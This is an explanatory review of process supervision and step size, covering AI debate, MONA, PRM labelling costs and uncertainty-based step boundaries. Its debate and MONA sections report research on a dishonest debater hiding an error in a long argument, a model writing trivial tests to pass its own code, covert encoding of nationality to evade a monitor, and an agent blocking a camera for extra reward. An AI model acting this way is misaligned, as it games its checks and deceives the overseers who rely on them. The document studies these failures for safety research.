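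One remedy is to make the checker write down what each step depends on. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a language model that judged whole proofs found the errors in eight of ten invalid ones. The two it missed made false mathematical claims that looked rigorous. A second system checked one step at a time and had to trace the premises and outside results behind each step. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify three valid ones. The test included only ten invalid proofs, but it suggests that small steps work better when the checker judges each one together with the premises and results it depends on.

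### A long argument with one hidden flaw

Tracing every premise requires reading every step. AI debate is a proposal for checking arguments that are too long to read in full. Two AI systems defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They break the argument into sub-claims, and the judge rules on only a few of them. The hope was that an honest debater would lead the judge straight to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

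In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this idea with human debaters, many on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and they called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, asserts it in support of the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the argument contains several substantial falsehoods, and nobody knows which sub-claims are false.

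Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a large number that a quick test shows to be composite but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the argument looks suspicious. They saw no way to distinguish the physics arguments, which raised no such suspicion, from honest ones.

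Suppose a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps of an argument, and we know that exactly one step is false but not which. The best estimate for each step alone is a 99.9% chance of being true, yet the argument gives the conclusion no support. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and taking the lowest gives 99.9%. Neither number shows that the argument fails, because we know only that one of the steps must be false, and scoring each step separately loses that information.

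Spot checks barely help. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, 20 clean checks raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 50.5%. Larger steps don't change this much, because the chance of finding the flaw depends on the share of the argument the judge reads. If the debaters merge the 1,000 steps into 100, 20 checks find the flaw 20% of the time, but the judge has then read 200 of the original steps.

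An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, the debaters had about 30 sub-claims after expanding less than half the tree. To side with the honest debater on a final sub-claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

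### Betting on where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

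Suppose the same 1,000-step argument is grouped into ten parts, each made of ten smaller parts of ten steps. The estimator can detect that one of the ten large parts is false but not which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false part either. It picks a part and challenges the 90% estimate as too low. If a judge could rule on that part directly, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. If the prover picks a true part, the estimator is off by only 0.1. Another round of the same strategy leaves it off by at most 0.01. Since obfuscation no longer benefits the prover, it does best by giving correct answers, which the protocol rewards separately.

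An honest prover can win only if it can answer every sub-claim correctly, so it can't rely on steps it has merely guessed. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

An argument that needs every step is hard to make stable. A 10% chance of error in each of ten necessary steps can make the conclusion certainly false, if exactly one step fails every time but not always the same one. So ρ is 10, and for n necessary steps it is n. By contrast, when two thirds of published studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do, however many studies there are. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones.

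If a correct argument is unstable, an estimator can make the protocol reject it by spreading small doubts over many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness but not of safety, because an honest estimator can still beat false arguments that are unstable. The loss is serious for mathematics, where proofs usually need every step. The researchers suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and keeping debate for the others.

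The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims per round, so q has to stay small. Barnes and Christiano's human debaters chose their sub-claims freely, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real disputes have a stable argument available. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability.

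In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since designed a protocol whose guarantee holds for every individual question. The second debater first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it is, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the sub-claims combine. If the original claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim, so the chance of ending on one after d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ.

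With three levels of two-thirds majorities, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. Each debate needs one human judgement, whereas reading everything would take 970,299 judgements with 99 studies at each level. For the 1,000-step argument that needs every step, ρ is 10 and the chance is 1 in 1,000, no better than picking a step at random. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. Any improvement would have to come from knowing more about the argument or about how people judge.

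### Plans spread over several actions

An agent can cause harm through a combination of actions that each look acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it multi-step when it requires two or more actions, none of which is enough by itself. An overseer who looks at one action at a time could approve every part of such a plan.

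Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, doesn't try to detect the plan. It removes the reward for making one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's action at step t to increase

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. An early action that makes a later reward easier to get is therefore worth learning, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA increases only

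rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but not for thorough ones. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

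In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, for whom the right decision was to accept, more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English one. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers swapped nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

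The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still encoded it covertly. They think the model was inclined not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a simple grid with two blocks, in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could push both in and collect two rewards. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

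In the first two settings, ordinary training also used step-level rewards, but they didn't prevent the hacks. The tests were correct and the summaries didn't mention nationality, so each first step earned its reward under the rule in use. MONA avoided the hacks because it didn't pass the second step's reward back to the first.

That protection disappears if approval depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each loan summary according to the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The hidden nationality signals came back because they influenced the copy's decisions too. The same concern applies to Wang and colleagues' rollout labels, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out as a source of approval.

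Lengthening the step weakens MONA in another way, because MONA only removes the incentive for hacks that take more than one step. In the programming task, the model writes the tests in one step and the code in the next. If a developer merged these steps, the reward for passing the tests would again affect how the model wrote the tests, and MONA would be the same as ordinary training. Even with separate steps, the model could still cheat within the second by writing code that returns the expected answer to each test.

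Similarly, in the grid experiment, the agent became more likely to block the camera when it could optimise over more steps at once. But when the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Short steps are therefore safest where the overseer can tell which actions will be useful later. They also rule out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

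Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough. If developers use it, they advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. They expect that limit to be strict for agents far more capable than people, but they don't know how short the steps would have to be.

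## What does it cost to label steps of different sizes, and does the expense pay?

Shorter steps require more labels, and the cost of labelling depends on whether the labels come from a person, a batch of rollouts or another language model.

### Paying people to read

PRM800K, the set of about 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, covers 12,000 problems and has about 11 labels per solution. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels, but about a quarter weren't used to train the process reward model, either because they served as quality checks or because the labeller couldn't complete the task.

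Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress. All other steps are negative. These definitions limit step size, because a correct step with too much arithmetic to check easily counts as negative. Labellers saw the final answer to each problem but no worked solution.

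In the first phase, labellers judged several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. For the other 95% of the data, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers complete solutions and ended each task at the first negative step.

If the first error is equally likely to be in any of n steps, a labeller who stops there gives (n + 1)/2 labels on average. That is 6.5 labels instead of 12 for a twelve-step solution, and 30.5 instead of 60 for a sixty-step one. The labeller reads roughly the same amount of text up to the error however finely the solution is divided, so the work grows more slowly than the number of labels. The benefit also grows slowly, because locating the error among n equally likely steps gives log₂(n) bits of information, which is 1.6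 bits for three steps, 3.6 for twelve and 5.9 for sixty.

Choosing the right solutions to label can save more labelling than stopping early. Lightman and colleagues mostly picked solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that had the wrong final answer, since the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Using a simulation in which their large PRM stood in for the human labellers, they estimated that this method is 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

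Hard proofs are much more expensive to label. The 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* are attempts by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at recent competition problems, mostly ones that call for a proof or another open-ended answer. Labelling their 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset of olympiad proofs the size of PRM800K would take some 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person, and would be very hard to afford. PRM800K itself surely took far less time, because its problems are easier and have short answers.

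Two choices affect the 16-minute figure. The annotators labelled every step instead of stopping at the first error, and they had to decide whether each later step depended on an earlier mistake. The researchers had also removed solutions written as a few long, dense steps, which would probably have taken longer per step.

A language model could do some of this labelling. In the same tests, GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the wrong ones. Weaker models accepted nearly every step. These results are from 2025, and current models are probably better.

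### Paying for computation

Rollouts label steps using computation instead of a human reader. Testing all n steps of a solution with k rollouts each takes nk completions, so halving the size of the steps doubles the number of completions. For Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, with eight rollouts from the end of each step. If those solutions averaged six steps each, the labelling took about 21 million completions.

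Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM. They needed only the first error, so they searched for it by repeated halving. Suppose a 16-step solution goes wrong at step 11:

1. Eight rollouts from the end of step 8. Some reach the right answer, so the error comes later.
2. Eight from the end of step 12. None do, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
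3. Eight from the end of step 10. Some do, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. Eight from the end of step 11. None do, so step 11 is the first error.

This takes about k log₂(n) completions, which is 32 here instead of 128.

| Steps | Completions, testing every step | Completions, halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 16 | 128 | 32 |
| 64 | 512 | 48 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 64 |

With binary search, finer steps require few extra completions. Going from 16 steps to 64 takes 384 more completions when testing every step, but only 16 more with binary search, which keeps halving the section to be searched until it is short enough to count as one step. Completions also get shorter towards the end of a solution, since the model writes only what is left. For a 600-token solution in 16 steps, testing every step would generate about 36,000 tokens, and binary search about 9,600.

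Luo and colleagues also kept the rollouts and ran new searches on them, favouring ones that went wrong from a promising start. This gave them 1.5 million step labels without human work. With a PRM trained on these labels, Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. The 69.4% comes from a vote among many answers, weighted by the PRM's scores, so some of the gain is due to voting.

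### When the search looks in the wrong half

Halving works only if a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong, an assumption Luo and colleagues state as "no false positives or negatives".

Suppose the 16-step solution drops a minus sign in step 5, restores it in step 7, and then makes an unrelated mistake in step 11. Rollouts from the end of step 8 succeed because the sign has already been restored. The search therefore discards the first eight steps and labels step 11 as the first error, so steps 5 and 6 pass as correct. Without the mistake in step 11, the final answer would have been right and there would have been no reason to search.

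Testing every step might have caught the mistake, because the share of successful rollouts would probably fall after step 5 and recover after step 7. But the drop would appear only in soft labels, since a hard label marks a step as good if even one rollout repairs the mistake. Reasoning models often backtrack, so this problem will be more common in their long chains than in the short solutions of 2024.

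The search can also mark a correct step as wrong if the model completing the solution is too weak. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct midpoint, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The search then moves into the correct half and marks a step there as the error. Such a failure can spoil the whole search, whereas it would spoil only one label if every step were tested separately. With 32 rollouts, the probability falls to about 3%. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) varies the number of rollouts, starting with six and allowing up to 32.

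*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests that expose bugs, reports that reviewers checked 450 rollout labels by hand, one for each step of 150 three-step examples, and corrected 46 (10.2%). If errors were independent, about 72% of these examples would have had no wrong label, but only 18% of 16-step examples would. The true error rate could be somewhat higher, because reviewers who see an existing label may let it stand even when it is doubtful.

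Rollouts also require a known answer to compare against. In *Hard2Verify*, where human labels cost the most, 78.5% of the problems are open-ended, so this cheaper method is mostly unavailable.

### How many steps can a model label at once?

A language model that labels steps can run out of room. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, when they trained models to reason without needless repetition. Their labeller, Claude Haiku 4.5, recorded which earlier steps each step relied on, not whether the steps were correct. The training then gave more credit to steps that later reasoning used.

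Solutions were split into steps at blank lines. For one model, this worked well, giving about 16 steps per solution and 77 tokens per step. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, the median solution had 174 steps, half of them no longer than 22 tokens, and one solution had 447 steps. Haiku, which labeled the steps, wrote about 18 tokens for each one and could write at most 4,096, enough for roughly 227 steps. It failed to produce a usable set of labels for 29% of the solutions.

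Zhou and colleagues therefore limited the number of steps and merged short neighbouring steps in any solution that exceeded the limit. They first tried 14 settings on a fixed set of 128 solutions. Labelling always succeeded with limits up to 100, but the success rate fell to 98% at 150, 88% at 200 and 80% at 250. They then trained the model for four updates with each of three limits.

| Step limit | Tokens per step | Labelling succeeded | Accuracy | Seconds per update |
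|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 152 | 99.2–99.4% | 61.4% | 461–644 |
| 100 | 87 | 98.6–99.6% | 59.6% | 491–677 |
| 150 | 73 | 95.3–96.3% | 59.0% | 495–836 |

They chose a limit of 50, which was the fastest and most accurate, but its lead in accuracy was small. The validation set had 510 problems, so 61.4% against 59.0% is a difference of about 12 problems after one short run each. They didn't train with a limit below 50, so even coarser steps might have done as well or better.

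"Succeeded" here means only that Haiku labelled every step in a usable format. In a separate test, it agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 77% of the dependencies, but that test didn't compare step limits. So the screening provides little evidence about how the step limit affects the accuracy of the labels.

In this case, the labels took about 12% of the training time and were worth having. The DeepSeek model scored 2.0 to 5.4 points higher on four mathematics tests with the full method than with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer. Updates took about 45% longer overall, mostly because of a second signal that measured how much each step raised the likelihood of the right answer. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the dependency credit among the steps of each solution on the other model, average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, so it mattered which steps got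 the credit.

### Does learning from answers alone need more data?

Step labels don't necessarily teach more than final answers do. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025; a different Jia from the one who trained a PRM on final answers) proved that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes requires no more data than reinforcement learning from step rewards. The preprint qualifies this with "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

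Coverage measures how well the existing data represent what a good policy would do. A common way to define it is

C = max P_good(s, a) / P_data(s, a),

where the maximum runs over every step, every situation s and every action a. If C is small, the data contain plenty of each situation that the good policy would meet.

In a hypothetical corridor of 20 rooms, each room has two doors to the next, and one of them earns a point. Walkers choose doors at random and learn only their total. Only about one walk in a million takes all 20 right doors, but C is just 2 because half of all walks use any given right door. Comparing the average totals of walkers who used a door and walkers who didn't shows which doors earn points, and a few hundred walks are enough.

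C can be very large for written reasoning. The situation at each step is everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in the first line never get back to the same situation. If a solution needs 20 correct choices and the model that wrote the data makes each one half the time, C is about a million. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that a practical amount of data is enough. In effect, the assumption excludes problems that the data-writing model almost never solves. Step labels should help most on those problems, since they can show that the first eight steps were right even if every final answer was wrong.

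The polynomial factor can also be large. Needing n² times as much data would still count as "no harder", although for 100 steps that is 10,000 times as much. The theorem is about earning reward, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on outcomes reasons soundly or that anyone could find its errors.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also proved that a policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM. The advantage is how much a step raises the expected reward compared with the policy's average step at that point. Anyone with rollouts can estimate it from their final answers, which gives some theoretical support to Math-Shepherd's kind of labelling. They conclude that where outcome supervision does worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithm.

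*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a result more favourable to step labels, though for training a checker instead of a policy. Its proof uses n hypothetical solution-writing models that reach the right answer equally often, each with extra errors at a different step. Only step labels can distinguish these models. According to the paper, using them requires 6.7 times fewer examples for 20-step solutions and 21.7 times fewer for 100-step ones, both equal to n / ln n. The result assumes that no step is redundant, and the paper recommends outcome supervision where nobody can verify that.

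With 20 steps per example, labelling every step takes three times as many labels as labelling only outcomes, even if it needs 6.7 times fewer examples. With 100 steps, it takes 4.6 times as many. It therefore saves money only if a step label costs less than about a third as much as an outcome label at 20 steps, or about a fifth at 100. It can't save money when a program checks the answer at almost no cost. It easily can when the alternative is a person reading a whole proof to decide whether it holds, because that person has to look for the first error anyway.

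A developer can also label only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a middle course in which every k-th step gets a label. This differs from using larger steps. If k is 5, an error confined to step 3 goes unlabelled, but a checker judging steps 1 to 5 as one block should reject the block.

### What finer rewards bought in training

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school word problems under five reward schemes. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for reasoning chains over 1.5 times the reference length. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The other three schemes mixed the two.

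| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

A ten-point lead for step rewards is large, but each figure comes from a single run. The 10% mixture did worse than no step reward. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted, but the result could also reflect variation between runs. The process reward also had more information, since it drew on complete worked solutions. Lightman and colleagues cite an earlier study of grade-school problems in which both kinds of supervision led to similar accuracy.

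*Reward Granularity in RLVR* reports results that contradict its abstract, which says process-only training produces more valid steps and chain lengths closer to the reference. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-only model's chains were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 60% for the 90% mixture. The process-only model's chains also deviated most from the reference length, by 6.5 steps against 3.6 for outcome-only training. The model got more answers right but reasoned less coherently, which makes process-only training a poor choice for anyone who wants step rewards to produce reasoning they can check.

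Coarse step rewards can improve finer behaviour. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes a medical system in which one model calls on specialised sub-agents. Training rewarded the final answer and the choice of sub-agent, but not the detailed evidence each sub-agent produced. The evidence improved anyway, probably because better choices meant the sub-agents worked on more relevant questions. Adding the step reward to outcome-only training improved final accuracy in four of six settings.

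For agents, rewards can also be too fine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, trained models to shop on a simulated website, WebShop, and to solve a box-pushing puzzle, VisualSokoban. One step was a complete turn, meaning the model's reasoning and the action that followed. Nobody labelled any steps. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of better and worse runs, and then scored each action by

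r = β log(p_reward / p_old),

where p_reward is the action's probability under the reward model, p_old is its probability under the previous version of the policy, and β sets the scale. An action scores well if the reward model finds it more likely than the old policy did. The same formula can score single tokens, which allows a direct comparison of step sizes.

| Reward | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
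|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and every token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Outcome and every step | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Rewarding each turn or each token beat rewarding only the outcome, and turn-level rewards beat token-level rewards by 7.1 and 3.9 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to noise, which builds up when every token in a long run gets a separate reward. These results also come from one run each. In a comparison averaged over three runs, the turn-level method reached 86.5% on WebShop, against 81.5% for PRIME, an existing method with token-level rewards, and 77.4% for outcome rewards alone. The order is the same, although PRIME also differs from the turn-level method in other ways.

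How the rewards were used in training mattered about as much as the size of the steps they scored. When Liu and colleagues kept turn-level rewards but added them directly to the outcome reward, instead of comparing steps with steps and whole runs with whole runs, success fell to 81.3% on WebShop and 88.3% on VisualSokoban, slightly worse than the token-level version on both tasks.

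## Do boundaries taken from the model's own uncertainty work better?

Line breaks and turns are easy to find, but a model may make several decisions within one line, or none. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so a developer can instead put step boundaries where these probabilities show that the model was unsure. PRMs trained on steps divided this way do well in some tests, but it is much less clear that the boundaries are the reason.

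### Cutting at unlikely tokens

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, define confidence as the probability the model gave to the token it went on to write (this is a different Liu from the one who trained the shopping agents):

cᵢ = p(sᵢ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

where q is the problem and sᵢ is the i-th token of the solution. They collect these values over all the sampled solutions and set a threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it. Each of those tokens ends a step. Eight rollouts from that point then give the step its label.

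Suppose a model working on the rectangle problem has written "So" and gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.3. It samples 5. If 0.3 is below the threshold, the step ends at "So 5", and the rollouts start right after the mistake.

Liu and colleagues place boundaries at 2% of tokens, citing Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. This is a weak reason for choosing a step size. A 2% rate gives one boundary per 50 tokens on average, or about twelve steps in a 600-token solution.

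In mathematics solutions from a Mistral model, line breaks and formulas each make up 3.9% of the tokens, but formulas make up 21% of the cut points and line breaks only 2.7%. The model was therefore a little surer of line breaks than of the average token. In solutions from a Llama model, line breaks make up 2.5% of the tokens and 6.7% of the cut points, so that model was less sure of them than of the average token.

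The 2.7% may also make these boundaries look more unusual than they are, because it counts only the cases where the model was unsure about ending the line. If the model was sure of the line break but unsure how to start the next line, the cut comes one token later and isn't included. Conjunctions account for 29% of the cut points, and some are probably cases of "so" at the start of a line.

For computer code, the method divides answers averaging 14.4 lines into an average of 5.69 steps. With eight rollouts per step, that takes about 46 completions per answer, compared with 115 if each line were a step. Liu and colleagues report that 80% of the cut points fall in comments, mostly comments that plan the next lines of code, and conclude that the model is less certain when planning code than when writing it. They say comments make up 19% of all tokens, but their detailed count puts comments at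 about 20% of lines and 74% of tokens. By that count, comments contain only slightly more cut points than their length would predict.

In mathematics, the training data cost less than 70% as much as the data for two earlier PRMs, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM. The boundaries don't account for all of this saving, since ER-PRM used 16 rollouts per step.

### Does it matter where the PRM reads?

A trained PRM can score a solution at any position, so Liu and colleagues tested whether low-confidence positions are better places to score. Each PRM picked one of 64 answers to each problem, first using scores from its usual positions and then using scores from five random positions.

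| PRM | Usual positions | Accuracy there | Accuracy at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep (Llama) | Low confidence | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| AdaptiveStep (Mistral) | Low confidence | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| ER-PRM (Llama) | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral) | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |

One AdaptiveStep model did 0.23 points better when scoring at its usual positions, and the other did 1.14 points worse. If the test set is the 1,319 grade-school problems, as the high scores suggest, those differences are about 3 and 15 problems. So any benefit of AdaptiveStep must come from training, where the boundaries decide which partial solutions get a label, rather than from scoring at uncertain tokens.

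The test can't show that training on those boundaries helped either, because it changes only where a finished PRM scores. To find out, someone would have to divide one set of solutions into steps both ways and train an otherwise identical PRM on each version. Liu and colleagues instead compared their PRMs with the released versions of ER-PRM and Math-Shepherd, which were trained on different solutions. With the same base model and each PRM scoring at its usual positions, AdaptiveStep beats ER-PRM on Llama but loses to Math-Shepherd on Mistral.

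Each side had an advantage in its training data. According to Liu and colleagues, the rival PRMs had trained on extra competition problems from the test part of the MATH dataset, though not on the 500 used for evaluation. The AdaptiveStep PRMs had learned from solutions by the same model whose answers they ranked in the table above. The code experiment used matched data, but it compared AdaptiveStep with an outcome reward model. A win there supports step labels in general and is only weak evidence about where to put the boundaries.

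A more natural use for these boundaries is to guide a model while it writes. Whenever the probability of the most likely next token fell below the confidence threshold, the PRM chose among the top candidates. On grade-school problems, the Llama-based AdaptiveStep PRM raised one model's accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%, while Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM lowered it to 75.7% and 75.1%. On competition problems, all three raised accuracy, from 25.0% to between 27.6% and 28.6%. Guiding a model this way requires a PRM to judge half-finished sentences, and one trained only at line breaks has had little training on those. Better judgment of half-finished sentences seems to me the method's most plausible advantage, though the training data differed here too.

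### Branching where many tokens are possible

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the possible next tokens. At position t it is

H = −Σ Pᵥ log Pᵥ,

where Pᵥ is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Their method, EDU-PRM, puts a boundary wherever H exceeds 1.0. With natural logarithms, three simple cases come out like this:

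| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | Boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | No |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | Yes |

An even choice between two tokens never reaches the threshold, even if the choice is between a right and a wrong sign. In the first row, if the model writes the 10% token, AdaptiveStep may well cut there, but EDU-PRM won't, because entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picks.

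At each boundary, EDU-PRM creates two branches, one for each of the two most likely tokens. Each branch then continues with the most likely token until the next boundary, where it branches again. Seven branchings in a row would give 128 solutions, and Cao and colleagues collected up to 100 per problem. EDU-PRM labels each piece using the final answers it leads to, so the branches also serve as rollouts.

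This produced 1.42 million training examples from 7,500 problems. Cao and colleagues say they used 1.5% as much data as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The 1.5% probably refers to problems, because if it referred to training examples, Qwen's PRM would have been trained on about 95 million of them.

They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, but only on whether each whole solution was correct, not on finding the first wrong step. Their results are therefore no evidence about error localisation, and aren't comparable with the ProcessBench F1 scores given earlier. These are the accuracies for models with 72 billion parameters:

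| Training method | Grade-school | Competition | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 74.5% | 77.8% | 71.0% |
| OmegaPRM, retrained | 90.5% | 79.8% | 66.1% |
| EDU-PRM, random sampling between boundaries | 71.0% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| EDU-PRM, likeliest token between boundaries | 94.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 96.0% | 87.8% | 79.8% |

The first four rows use the same problems and the same base model, so this is a fairer comparison than AdaptiveStep's. The standard EDU-PRM clearly beats both older methods, but the version with random sampling, which uses the same entropy rule, does slightly worse than Math-Shepherd on all three sets. Entropy boundaries alone therefore didn't produce the advantage, which depended on how the model wrote the text between them. Cao and colleagues suggest that random sampling added noise.

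The method also failed with a smaller model. At 7 billion parameters, EDU-PRM scored between 51.7% and 56.2% on sets where half the solutions were correct, which is little better than guessing. Qwen's PRM of the same size scored between 74.1% and 88.8%.

The boundaries may also bunch together, which would make errors harder to locate. When Cao and colleagues used the same branching to generate answers, many of the branch points came near the start, probably partly because the number of branches was limited. A mistake late in such a solution would fall in one very long piece.

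### Do the boundaries survive training?

A policy's probabilities change during training, so boundaries based on them move too. Training often makes a model more certain, and a fixed threshold could then produce fewer and fewer boundaries.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, avoid running out of boundaries by ranking tokens by entropy. They take the top five and drop any within ten tokens of another, which leaves at most six segments however long the solution is. They also argue that the entropy peaks stay meaningful, citing an earlier study which found that high-entropy tokens generally gained entropy during training while the others stayed about the same, so the peaks should stand out more over time. Ding and colleagues don't report measuring this in their own runs.

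Their method gives every token in a segment the same training signal,

A = (r − 0.5) / 0.289 + (R − R̄),

where r is the PRM's score for the segment, R is the reward for the final answer and R̄ is the average reward of the group of answers to that problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on 500 competition problems, changing only how they cut the solutions.

| Cuts | Accuracy |
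|---|---|
| Random | 2.4% |
| Equal lengths | 29.8% |
| Entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| No segments (GRPO) | 61.2% |

This looks like strong support for entropy boundaries, especially as the model scored 49.8% before training. Ding and colleagues think badly placed cuts mix correct and incorrect reasoning in the same segment, so training rewards some mistakes and penalizes some sound reasoning.

However, a fall to 2.4% suggests that training broke down, which can happen in this set-up for reasons other than where the cuts fall. Another run kept the entropy cuts and changed only how the PRM's scores were scaled. Its accuracy reached 64.0%, then dropped to almost zero from the sixth pass through the data. The formula also gives the PRM a lot of influence. In a group where half the answers are right, with rewards of 1 and −1, a right answer adds 1 to the signal, but a segment score of 0.1 subtracts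 1.38. If the PRM gives low scores to text that stops in an odd place, random cuts could teach the policy to avoid good reasoning.

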